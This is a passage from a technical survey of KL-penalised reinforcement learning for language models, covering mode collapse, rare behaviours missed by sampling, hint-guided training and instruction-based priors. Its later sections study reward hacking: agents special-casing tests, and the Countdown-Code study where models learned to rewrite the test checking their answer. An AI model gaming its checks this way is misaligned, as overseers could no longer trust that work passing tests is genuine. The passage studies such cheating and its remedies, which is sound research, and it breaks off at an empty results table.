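Forward and reverse KL did equally well on BIRD, and both did better than no penalty. The forward method did better than the reverse penalty on problems unlike those in training, where the reverse penalty did no better than no penalty on Spider and worse than no penalty on mathematics. The ratio formula applies only to the prompts used in training, so these results don't contradict it. The results are better evidence that rehearsal helps than that one direction of KL is better than the other.

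A variant of the method used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two policies with their average. When rehearsal covered only the 692 of 8,958 problems that the untrained model had solved on all eight attempts, pass@16 on BIRD was 73.5%. Applying both the reward and the rehearsal to every problem raised this to 76.6%, but accuracy when the model gave only its most likely answer was lower than after training with no penalty.

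Other comparisons are less favourable to forward KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both directions within one algorithm while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics. Reverse KL worked better. The paper suggests that forward KL kept the policy's choices more varied than was useful for mathematics. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of direction, but it measured performance rather than the number of different solutions.

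*Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) suggests why the two directions of KL may behave differently during training. Let x be a sampled token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, and η the penalty's weight. Reverse KL subtracts η(ln x + 1) from the token's training signal, while forward KL adds η/x. A token whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its reference value gets 4.6η more from reverse KL, and 99η more from forward KL, than a token whose probability has not changed. Forward KL therefore pushes a disappearing token's probability back up much more strongly, provided that the policy still samples it. It does little to lower the probability of tokens that have become too common, and the paper favours the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a compromise.

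Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame reverse KL, but their argument better supports blaming the target distribution. They treat GRPO as training with no entropy bonus, which leaves only the highest-reward response in the target. A policy that matched this target would give only that response, whichever divergence it minimised. They instead build a broader target from each group of rollouts, giving more weight to better-rewarded responses, and train the policy towards it. On text versions of hard optimisation problems, this raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9%. They call the method an approximation to forward KL, but for numerical stability they minimise the squared difference between the two distributions, so the gain is evidence for the broader target more than for the forward direction.

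### How training can narrow a policy further

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame neither the penalty nor its direction. They consider a policy that chooses between outcomes and follows the gradient of expected reward. If p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward, then

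d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂.

The more common outcome therefore becomes even more likely relative to a rarer one, even when both earn the same above-average reward. Methods A and B begin at 30% and 2%, and the advantage of a correct answer is 0.68, so A's lead in log-probability initially grows at a rate of 0.68 × 0.28, or 0.19. The growth slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero.

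In the paper's grid-world experiment, two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. A policy that used every path equally would reach the second destination one time in six. A policy trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus reached both destinations early in training but ended up going to the first almost every time.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable for any algorithm that maximises expected reward, with or without a KL penalty, but their theorem covers only plain gradient ascent on the scores that determine the probabilities, with no KL term in the objective. The relative entropy method of Peters and colleagues multiplies each outcome's probability by an exponential of its advantage, so the ratio between equally rewarded outcomes doesn't change. With a KL penalty, the only optimum also keeps the reference policy's ratio between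 such outcomes.

The result still matters for training with a penalty, because the penalty's gradient is zero when the policy starts as a copy of the reference. A's lead therefore begins to grow as quickly as it would without the penalty. The penalty pulls the ratio back towards 15 to 1 only after the policy has moved, and the strength of that pull is proportional to β. A run with a small β could end long before the ratio recovers. This would explain why policies collapse further than the optimum does, and why the SQL styles and the random numbers could both collapse despite nearly equal rewards.

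Chance can also narrow a policy. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a very small transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points, with a reward of 1 for any valid route. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems, but the variety of its routes kept falling until it gave only one per problem. In this form of training, each update makes the sampled route slightly more likely. These changes cancel out on average, but a route that becomes rare by chance is seldom sampled again. The researchers prove that, once all answers are correct, the policy's expected divergence from an even spread over the valid next steps never decreases. GRPO avoids this problem once every response in a group is correct, because the group then produces no update.

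With a KL penalty, the same model kept many routes but did not reach full accuracy. A larger penalty preserved more variety but reduced accuracy further. So a reverse KL penalty can preserve more variety than no penalty, even if it preserves less than some other methods. The BIRD results are consistent with this, but the mathematics results in the same study are not. The two studies measured different things, because the mathematics problems, unlike those used to study routes, were not of the kind used in training.

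d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, found the same trade-off in a language model. Their tasks include colouring graphs and writing Python programs, and an automatic check identifies which solution each correct response uses. They measure variety as the probability that two correct responses use different solutions. When they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a range of penalty weights, larger weights preserved more variety but reduced the share of problems solved within eight attempts. The penalty could preserve only the variety that the reference already had.

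### Remedies that work on rare solutions

Sinha and colleagues' remedy divides each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the group of rollouts. They tested it on reasoning problems with many valid answers and measured the share of those answers the trained model produced. This share rose from 16% with ordinary GRPO to 44% with the remedy on inferring causes, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% on logical rules. Every method compared had a KL penalty towards the original model, so the penalty alone had not prevented the narrowing. The remedy needs a reliable way to tell when two responses reach the same outcome, and its results varied considerably with group size.

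d'Aliberti and colleagues leave the task reward unchanged. They store the first correct example of each solution the model finds, then keep training on the stored examples, giving each solution equal weight. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, combining this with a recent training objective increased the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 90% relative to a GRPO variant, and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. It also compared well with the KL penalty. Averaged over three kinds of task, matching its variety with a penalty meant solving fewer problems, but on the Python task and one planning task the reference was varied enough for the penalty to do better.

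These remedies could undo the effect of guidance text. If special-cased code passes the tests, MARA would give it a bonus because it is rare under the instructed reference, cancelling the instruction's effect. Dividing rewards by frequency would favour it because it is rare among the rollouts. Replay would train on it as often as on a genuine repair if the checker counted it as a separate solution. A developer who wants varied solutions but no special-casing would have to exclude special-cased code before applying any of these remedies, which requires a check that the original reward lacked.

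## Rare behaviours that training never samples, and hints that raise their probability

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviours that the policy samples. Even if the best policy would show a behaviour almost every time, a training run can end without producing an example of it. This limit applies with or without a KL penalty, and guidance text can relax it by making the behaviour more likely to appear.

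### The chance of seeing a behaviour at all

If a behaviour has probability p in each rollout, the chance that it appears at least once in N independent rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A run of 16,000 rollouts has about a 1.6% chance of sampling a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once. A 50% chance takes about 690,000 rollouts, and a 95% chance takes about 3 million. If this behaviour earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the exact optimal policy at β = 0.05 shows it 99.8% of the time, yet more than 98% of 16,000-rollout runs would never sample it. These calculations hold the behaviour's probability p fixed, but in a real run p drifts because training on other rollouts changes the same weights.

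Often a behaviour is specific to one problem, so only the rollouts for that problem can sample it. The main runs in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* had 500 steps, each with 128 problems from a set of 15,000 and usually 8 rollouts per problem. That makes 512,000 rollouts in total but only about 34 per problem. A solution that the model finds once in a hundred attempts would have a 71% chance of never appearing in those 34 rollouts.

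The same arithmetic applies to behaviour the developer does not want. In the earlier coding example, the reference special-cases the tests on 5% of attempts without guidance and on 0.001% with an instruction against it. In 16,000 rollouts, the uninstructed agent would special-case about 800 times, while the instructed agent would have only a 15% chance of doing so at all. So the instruction makes special-casing harder to learn even without a KL penalty. This protection weakens in longer runs, because in 500,000 rollouts the instructed agent would special-case about five times, and each occurrence makes the next more likely if the reward favours special-casing.

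### When every rollout in a group fails

GRPO needs more than a large number of rollouts. It measures each response's advantage against the average of its group of G responses, so if all of them fail, or all of them succeed, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G,

which is close to Gp when p is small. With groups of eight, it is 7.7% for a success rate of 1%, 83% for a success rate of 20%, and 99% for a success rate of 50%.

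When every response in a group fails, a KL penalty can still change the policy, but with an ordinary reference it only pulls the policy back towards where it started. Some algorithms compare each reward with the average of the whole batch rather than the group, so the failed responses get negative advantages. This makes those failures less likely but provides no information about what would have worked.

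Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested the obvious remedies on mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct almost never solved. With ordinary training, the model eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them. Adding an entropy bonus did not make more of them solvable, and neither did loosening the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. Both made the model's choices increasingly random. Mixing in easier problems sped up early progress, but the model ended up solving fewer hard problems than when it trained on those alone, because training kept improving its performance on problems where it already earned reward.

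Training directly on pass@k made results worse as k increased. An earlier section showed that, at the exact optimum, a pass@k objective raises the probability of a rare success much more than the ordinary objective does. But it does this by giving successes more weight, which has no effect until the policy samples one.

### Zeros that the sampler creates

A rare behaviour can still appear by chance, unless the sampler excludes it. Many samplers discard unlikely tokens at every step. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives a formula that divides the probability of each token in an allowed set by the set's total probability and assigns every other token a probability of zero.

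*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes the usual rules for choosing the set of allowed tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's, and ε-sampling keeps every token above a fixed probability.

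Suppose three tokens could come next, with probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%, and the top-p threshold is 95%. The first two total 96%, so the sampler never draws the third. If the only correct method begins with that token, no number of rollouts will find it, even though sampling without the threshold would draw it one time in 25. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) describes such tokens as unreachable. However, updates from other rollouts can shift the probabilities enough to bring a token back into the allowed set, and so can guidance text that makes it more likely.

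Training also cannot penalise a bad habit that truncation always excludes from the samples, so the habit could appear after deployment if the developer then samples without truncation.

### How hint-guided training works

Many recent methods respond to failed groups by putting a hint in the model's context, such as the opening of a known solution, a plan, or advice about a mistake.

1. Sample a group of responses to the original problem and check them.
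2. If at least one is correct, update the model as usual. If all of them fail, add a hint to the prompt.
3. Sample a new group with the hint in context, and check it with the same reward.
4. If the new group contains a success, use it to update the model.
5. Weaken the hint as the model improves, and remove it for the final test.

The methods differ mainly in the fourth step, where some keep the hint in context for the update and others delete it.

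*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) introduces RGPO, which gives the model part of a reference solution as a hint, then removes the hint before training on the response. RGPO splits the solution into equal segments and shows none of them in the first pass through the data. After each pass, it reveals one more segment for a problem if every unhinted response failed, and hides one if any succeeded. With four unhinted responses per problem, the hint shrinks on average once the model's unaided success rate passes about 16%. RGPO keeps a hinted response only if it earns a higher reward than every unhinted one, then trains on it as a demonstration for the original prompt.

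*Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar procedure to an agent that writes code to examine images. When all eight of the agent's attempts fail, a stronger model solves the problem, and the method turns a verified solution into a hint that leaves out the answer. The agent then tries eight more times with the hint, and the method removes the hint for the update.

### Hints compared with more sampling

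A developer could spend the same effort on extra unhinted attempts. Phan and colleagues compare the two options. Let p be the success rate without a hint, s the success rate with one after the unhinted attempts have failed, K the number of unhinted attempts, and M the number of hinted ones. The chances of finding at least one success are

with hints: 1 − (1 − p)^K · (1 − s)^M,

without hints: 1 − (1 − p)^(K+M).

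For the same number of responses, hints do better exactly when s, the probability of the behaviour with a hint, is greater than p, the probability without one. Suppose p is one in a million and s is 10%. Four attempts with hints and four without have a 34% chance of producing the behaviour at least once, compared with 0.0008% for eight attempts without hints. This comparison leaves out the work of obtaining the hints.

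They also prove a theorem about how learning time grows as the starting success rate p₀ approaches zero, for a single problem with two possible responses, one right and one wrong, and no KL penalty. Plain GRPO samples a group of b responses on each visit to the problem and cannot change the policy until a group contains both the right and the wrong response. This takes at least 1/(b · p₀) visits on average. With eight responses per visit and a one-in-a-million starting rate, the average is at least 125,000 visits.

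The analysis of RGPO assumes that a strong enough hint produces a success with at least some fixed probability, however small p₀ is. Each accepted success then raises the log-odds of the right response by at least a fixed amount, so the expected number of visits grows only in proportion to log(1/p₀). If the right response were a thousand times rarer, plain GRPO would need about a thousand times as many visits, while RGPO would need only about 50% more accepted successes to reach even odds.

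The two-response model leaves out the main difficulty with hints. On a real problem, the policy could succeed with the hint in ways that do not help it once the hint is gone. This cannot happen in the two-response model because the same single response is right with or without the hint.

### A simulation with imperfect hints

In Phan and colleagues' simulation, each artificial problem requires a sequence of decisions, and a response earns a reward only if all of them are right. Hard problems contain four decisions on which the untrained policy picks at random among 16 options, so it gets all four right at most once in about 65,000 attempts. The policy can also skip the reasoning and guess one of 100 answers. The hints come from a reference solution that is always wrong about three of the eight kinds of hard decision. The complete solution also reveals the answer.

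After three passes through 512 problems, the accuracy on new hard problems without hints was as follows.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 0.0% |
| GRPO plus a GRPO update with hints in context | 0.4% |
| GRPO plus imitation of the reference solutions | 12.8% |
| RGPO, keeping every hinted response | 12.8% |
| RGPO, always showing the complete solution | 1.0% |
| RGPO | 99.5% |

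Imitating the reference solutions also taught the policy their errors, and RGPO without its check on hinted responses did no better. When the complete solution was always visible, the policy learned to state the answer. It reached 71% on the hard training problems but did no better than guessing on new ones.

The full method accepted only 7.4 hinted responses per run on average. That was enough because the same eight kinds of hard decision recur across problems, and getting one right on one problem makes the others easier. Real problems may have less in common, so this success rate is weak evidence of how well the method would work on them.

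The gain was smaller but still substantial with Qwen2.5-3B, a real language model. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, tested without hints, was 16.1% before training, 19.7% after GRPO and 26.8% after RGPO. The check in this experiment mostly concerns the final answer, so training can also reinforce bad reasoning. In one accepted response that Phan and colleagues print, the model reaches the correct answer through a spurious argument about perfect numbers, which training would reinforce along with the answer.

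### Hints that the model writes, and hints from a trained helper

Other methods let a model write the hints. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, the model being trained reads a reference solution and condenses it into a plan. If every attempt in a group fails, the method tries up to three levels of increasingly detailed plans until one produces a success. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a second model to write hints from the problem, the reference solution and one failed attempt. Both methods keep the hint in context for the update and use no KL penalty.

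The two studies trained on the same 15,000 mathematics problems and tested without hints. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Self-written hints | Trained helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.8% | 21.9% | 23.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.8% | 41.1% | 42.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 65.8% | 68.7% | 70.0% | not tested |

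The gains over GRPO are consistent but modest, between 1.2 and 3.1 points, and they require longer training. Training with self-written hints took 2.3 times as long as GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, and the trained helper made each step 2.6 times as long on that model and 3.8 times as long on Llama. Neither study's table includes a GRPO run with the same computing time. A faster version of self-hinting, which adjusts the hint only once per pass, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and kept about half of the gain on Llama.

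Self-written hints let training use more problems. With GRPO, Llama never solved 40% of the training problems during the whole run, and with hints this share fell to 30%. For Qwen3-4B the share fell only from 1.3% to 1.0%, yet accuracy still rose by 1.3 points, so reaching previously unsolved problems probably explains only part of the benefit. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) found a larger change in a product recommendation system. By the end of training, 55% of groups on one dataset and 63% on another gave no signal without hints, compared with 12% and 17% with hints.

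### When a hinted success carries over

Suppose a solution needs an unusual opening, which the model finds 1% of the time, and a difficult second half, which it then completes 1% of the time. The model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A hint that supplies the opening raises the success rate to 1%, which is enough for training to improve the second half. If the model learns to complete the second half 50% of the time, it succeeds once in 200 attempts without the hint, which is often enough for ordinary training to continue.

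Qu and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. They train on hard problems both with and without the opening of a human-written solution. When given the opening, the model often backtracks and reconsiders it, so it passes through some intermediate states that it could also reach unaided. Training on those states helps the model both with and without the opening. Their method solved 10% more of the hard training problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

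Xia and colleagues put a number on how far a success depends on its hint. The hint reliance of a response y is

log π(y | x, h) − log π(y | x),

where h is the hint. This is the same kind of log ratio as the guidance bonus from an earlier section, with the current policy in place of the reference. If ρ is the average reliance of the successful hinted responses and s is the success rate with the hint, then the success rate without the hint is at least s · e^(−ρ). For a hinted success rate of 50%, a reliance of 2 guarantees an unhinted rate of at least 6.8%, but a reliance of 10 guarantees only 0.002%.

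The helper receives a higher reward for hints with low reliance, which led it to write shorter and more general ones. For a geometry problem, it suggested expressing an intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminating the parameter, while a helper trained without this incentive wrote 108 words setting up the equations. The incentive raised average accuracy from 23.7% to 24.6% on Llama and from 42.7% to 44.2% on Qwen2.5-7B.

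In practice, the method divides reliance by the length of the response, which removes the guarantee. A reliance of 0.02 per token adds up to 10 over 500 tokens, but would lower the helper's reward by only about 6%. Low reliance also doesn't prevent hints from leaking answers. One published hint describes the length of a diagonal as "just above 25", and the correct answer is exactly 25.

Phan and colleagues prove a related result for methods that delete the hint. Let D be the KL divergence of the accepted hinted responses from the model's unhinted successes. If training lowers the average loss on the accepted responses by L, the log of the unhinted success rate rises by at least L − D. This guaranteed rise is close to L when the hinted successes resemble ones the model might have produced without the hint, because D is then small. If they differ greatly, the model may learn to imitate those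 particular responses without solving the problem more often.

The evidence on whether to delete the hint from the update conflicts. In an ablation on Qwen3-4B, *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* reports 59.2% accuracy with the hint kept and 56.5% with it deleted. Phan and colleagues' simulation strongly favours deleting it. The results may differ because RGPO trains only on verified successes from the hinted group, while the self-hinting variant that deleted the hint also lowered the probability of failed responses given the unhinted prompt, which had not produced them.

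Wang and colleagues delete the hint but weight each token by its probability without the hint divided by its probability when sampled with the hint. By itself, this ratio gives the least weight to the tokens whose probability the hint raised most. A token with a probability of 50% with the hint and 0.5% without it gets a weight of only 0.01.

### When it fails to carry over

*Teach to Learn* (2026) warns that even effective hints can favour solving with a hint over solving without one. In *ADHint*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) observed an extreme case when they put hinted and unhinted responses to the same problem into one GRPO group. The hinted responses succeeded more often and so received most of the positive advantages. The reward of hinted responses kept rising while that of unhinted responses collapsed, until the model could no longer solve problems without hints.

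Their own method sets the length of each hint by how often the model fails, and adjusts the advantages for how easy the hinted problem was. On six visual reasoning benchmarks, it raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 58.6%, compared with 56.5% for GRPO. Three earlier hint methods scored 25.6%, 43.7% and 51.8%, all worse than using no hints.

Hints can also make learning faster but narrower. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compared plain GRPO with two versions that added hints, one using pseudocode and the other naming the key algorithmic idea. Plain GRPO took 170 steps to reach a success rate on the training material that the pseudocode version reached in 70 and the key-idea version in 60. At that same success rate, the hinted versions did about as well as plain GRPO on close variants but transferred less to distant problems.

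In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and supplied each problem's physical setup in five different ways. The extra information changed the model during training, but Yang could not show that it improved results on new problems beyond plain reinforcement learning. The run was small, so it may have missed a modest effect. The success rate on a problem rose only after the model had sampled a success on it, as the sampling limit predicts.

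### Reshaping the reference itself

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, change the reference instead of the prompt. (SAGE here stands for "Shaping Anchors for Guided Exploration". The self-hinting method uses the same acronym.) They multiply the reference's probability for each response by a positive guide function q(x, y), and penalise divergence from the product. The optimum becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ q(x, y) · π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

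Multiplying the reference policy by q is equivalent to adding β log q to the reward. A prompted reference is the special case where q is π_ref(y | x, g)/π_ref(y | x), so guidance text and SAGE are both ways of reshaping a reference.

Lee and colleagues prove that a large enough q can raise the probability of any correct response above any chosen threshold below 1, as long as that probability isn't zero. If ordinary training would leave a response at one in a million, q for that response must be more than 100 times the average q to bring it above one in 10,000. They acknowledge that a response with probability zero stays at zero. The theorem also requires q to be large for the right responses, which nobody can identify in advance.

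Their best version therefore sets q to 1 at most positions and higher where the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold. This favours responses that pass through more high-entropy positions, in the hope that different lines of reasoning begin there. It does not directly favour unlikely tokens, because q is the same for every possible next token at a given position.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its results over three sets of mathematics problems.

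| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with a reverse KL penalty | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO with no KL penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with a forward KL penalty | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| GRPO with the reshaped reference | 28.4% | 72.9% |

The reshaped reference did best on both measures, but by margins comparable to the variation between seeds on the individual datasets. Keyword matching identified proof by contradiction in 3.3% of its correct solutions to one set of competition problems, compared with 0.8% for GRPO. This suggests the method can expose a rare kind of solution. On a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, the method increased pass@1 by only 0.3 points over GRPO, and pass@64 stayed slightly below its level before training.

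Lee and colleagues' results give little support to their claim that the reverse KL penalty keeps rare solutions out of reach. Removing the penalty raised the training reward and lowered both pass rates. If the penalty had been the main obstacle, pass@256 should have improved without it. The sampling limit explains the result more easily, because removing the penalty does not help training find a solution the policy never samples.

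## Experiments with instructions during training

A developer can put an instruction in the reference policy's prompt, where it acts as a prior on actions, or in the prompt of the agent being trained. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) is an early direct test of an instructed prior. Its method, InstructRL, trains a game-playing agent to score well while staying close to what a language model would do given a written instruction. The aim was to help agents coordinate with people, rather than to prevent bad behaviour. In many cooperative games several conventions score equally well, and an agent that learns by playing with copies of itself can settle on one that no human partner would guess.

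### How the instruction enters training

At each turn, a program describes the situation and the possible actions in words, and the language model, with the instruction in its context, assigns each action a probability p(a | s, g). The model does not play the game itself, and it stays fixed during training. Hu and Sadigh built these probabilities into two standard algorithms.

The first is Q-learning, in which an agent estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a, and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. In their version the agent takes the action that maximises

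Q(s, a) + β log p(a | s, g),

and uses the same rule to pick the next action when it updates its estimates. (They write the weight as λ.) The action that maximises this sum also maximises p · exp(Q/β), so apart from random exploration the agent always takes the most likely action of the tilted distribution. However, Q counts only rewards from the game. The soft action value in the exact optimum also subtracts later penalties.

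The second algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the action probabilities directly. The PPO version adds an ordinary penalty of β · KL(π ‖ p) at each turn. In both versions the game agent never receives the instruction as input, so both use reference-only guidance.

### A code for five balls

The first test was a small game called Say-Select. Alice and Bob face five balls, each worth +1 or −1. Only Alice can see the values. She says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either takes a ball or ends the game. A ball that Bob takes goes back on the table with a value of −1. The players can earn the maximum score with many different codes, and ordinary Q-learning settled on different ones with different random seeds.

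Hu and Sadigh instructed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, that Bob should select the same number as his partner. They used the model's predictions as Bob's prior, with a weight of 0.25. All ten seeds reached the same code, in which Bob takes the ball Alice names and ends the game when she says the same number twice in a row.

The instruction doesn't mention ending the game, and if Bob followed it literally, he would take the ball again. By then the ball is worth −1, so he would score one point less than if he stopped. At a weight of 0.25, the prior could outweigh that loss only if it made taking the ball more than e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as stopping. So the instruction determined which of many equally good codes the players used, but the reward overrode it where following it would have lost a point.

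### Two ways to play Hanabi

Hanabi is a much harder cooperative card game, with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and use a limited supply of hints about colour or rank to help each other play cards in the right order. Experienced players often let one kind of hint mean "play this card" and the other "keep this card". Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction that makes colour hints the signal to play, and another that does the same for rank hints. The agents scored nearly the same on average when playing with themselves.

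| Algorithm | No instruction | Colour instruction | Rank instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 23.96 | 23.78 | 23.92 |
| PPO | 24.25 | 24.25 | 24.10 |

The agents' strategies were quite different, though. The uninstructed Q-learning agent used both kinds of hint to point out playable cards, while the instructed agents relied heavily on the kind named in their instruction.

The prior that achieved this was weak. For each pair of a partner's move and a possible response, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether the agent should respond that way, and recorded 1 if "yes" was more likely than "no" and 0 otherwise. They converted these scores into probabilities, making a "no" action 37% as likely as a "yes" action in the Q-learning version and 14% as likely in the PPO version, so the prior excluded no legal action. With the initial Q-learning weight of 0.15, the instruction could change the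 choice between two actions only when their expected returns differed by less than 0.15, about a seventh of a card if each card played earns 1.

They also reduced the weight β during training. In Q-learning they halved it four times, ending near 0.009. In PPO they lowered it from 0.05 to 0.01 and kept it there for the last two-thirds of the run. The agents nevertheless kept the instructed conventions. In theory, an instruction has less influence relative to reward as β falls, but here following the instruction had come to earn more reward, because once one player uses colour hints to mean "play this", a partner who reads them differently loses points.

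All the agents also started from an existing policy that used colour and rank hints equally, so neither strategy was rare. The experiment therefore shows that an instruction can steer training towards one of several common strategies that score about the same, but it doesn't test whether an instruction can suppress a forbidden strategy that scores higher.

The method still worked when the prior contained mistakes. With simpler instructions, GPT-3.5 got about 3% of the questions wrong, but the resulting agents were nearly interchangeable with the originals. Randomly flipping 10% to 15% of the prior's answers also made no noticeable difference.

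### Playing with people

Ten people each played one game with the uninstructed Q-learning agent, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they had not read, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed agent | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction not shown | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

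A team that makes three wrong plays loses the game and scores zero. The games that people finished averaged 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8, so nearly all the benefit came from avoiding lost games. Training with an instruction made the agent a better partner only when people also knew the instruction. With only ten participants, the averages have standard errors of two to three points. Nobody read a description of the uninstructed agent's strategy, so the test can't separate the benefit of an instructed agent from the benefit of knowing how any partner plays.

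### Priors that leave actions out

A prior built from a few samples behaves differently from the one in Hanabi. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2024) prompted a fixed language model with a task, the current situation and a list of permitted actions. They sampled five proposals and let a Q-learning agent choose only among those, so every other action had zero probability at that step. They prove that the method approaches the tilted distribution as the number of proposals grows. With five proposals, an action that the model would propose 20% of the time is missing from about a third of the sets. That action can still appear when the agent returns to the same situation, but the agent can never choose an action that the model never proposes.

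Excluding actions can help when many of them are bad. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks with up to 50 possible actions at a step, the language model alone completed 19% of the training tasks. Using learned values to choose among five actions proposed by the model raised this to 62%. At test time, ten proposals gave 77% but fifteen gave 65%, which the researchers attribute to actions whose values the agent had not learned. In a cooking game, learning from a fixed dataset took about 1,000 examples with the language model as a prior, while the same algorithm without it failed with 12,000.

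Results also depend on how a developer turns text into a prior. Yan and colleagues got the 19% by letting the model write freely and matching its text to an action. When they instead used the probabilities the model assigned to the wording of each permitted action, the model completed none of the tasks.

They also trained a small language model with PPO and a KL penalty towards the distribution formed by the five proposals. Taken literally, that penalty is infinite for any policy that gives some probability to an action outside the five, so a working implementation has to approximate it. Five proposals worked better than one, probably because they were more likely to include the best action.

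### References that are too sure of themselves

A reference whose distribution is too narrow in situations its training data didn't cover can cause problems, even if it gives every action some probability. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots, using neural networks trained on an expert's movements as references. Each reference gives a normal distribution over movements. Its variance should grow in situations far from the demonstrations, but it shrank almost to zero.

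If the policy's average movement differs from the reference's by d, and the reference's variance is σ², the KL divergence includes a term d²/(2σ²). For d = 0.5, this term is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. Its gradient also grows as the variance shrinks, so the penalty pulls the policy hardest towards the reference where the reference's variance is smallest, even if the reference is unreliable there.

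To confirm that the variance was responsible, Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference's average movements at a level that earned 60% of the best possible reward and changed only the variance. Smaller variances produced very large penalties and gradients, unstable training and lower rewards. In a door-opening task, references with variances from ordinary neural-network methods led to success rates of at most 20%, while a reference with the same average movements but a variance that rises away from the demonstrations led to nearly 100%. The poor references already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so simply imposing a minimum did not solve the problem.

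Language models choose among tokens or named actions, where the penalty is milder because it grows only with the logarithm of an action's rarity under the reference policy. But if an instruction makes the reference policy assign very low probability to a good action, the penalty can still keep that action rare.

The yes-or-no scores in Hanabi avoided this problem. Under the rank instruction, after a hint about cards A and C, GPT-3.5 gave "yes" a probability of 4% for playing card B and less than 0.01% for playing some other cards, although the hint was not about any of these cards. If Hu and Sadigh had used those figures as relative probabilities, this meaningless difference would have been worth at least 0.9 at their initial weight, instead of zero.

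### Successors that use the instruction differently

Some later methods give the policy an instruction as input instead of putting it in a prior. *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) gives an agent a set of short tips for a monster-fighting game. One policy selects a tip every few steps, and another acts with that tip as part of its input. The agent uses reward to learn when each tip is useful, and the selecting policy earns an extra reward when the tip resembles the situations that follow. The method outperformed agents that took in all the tips at once. This is evidence that selecting relevant advice helps, but it doesn't test whether a penalty keeps an agent close to the advice.

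The planning model in *SkillShift-Bench* is closer to InstructRL. It multiplies a prior from a web agent's learned skills by exp(Q/β) and estimates Q from recent experience so that the agent can adapt when a website changes. But the practical version only reranks candidate actions at test time, without further training.

### Forbidding a model to cheat

None of the experiments described so far rewards an agent for breaking its instruction. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment that does. The model must combine numbers to reach a target, and it returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. It earns the reward if the test passes, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test. Because the puzzle is simple arithmetic, the researchers can tell exactly which it did.

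Only two of eight models learned to cheat when training started directly with reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. After this, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from almost no cheating to over 96%.

They used this model to compare several remedies. One was a line in the prompt that forbade changing the test and told the model to use legitimate arithmetic. A stricter version, partly in capitals, forbade any trick to get round the checks and warned that an attempt would invalidate the solution. The other remedies were penalising detected cheating in the reward and removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning.

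| Remedy | Cheating | Puzzles genuinely solved |
|---|---|---|
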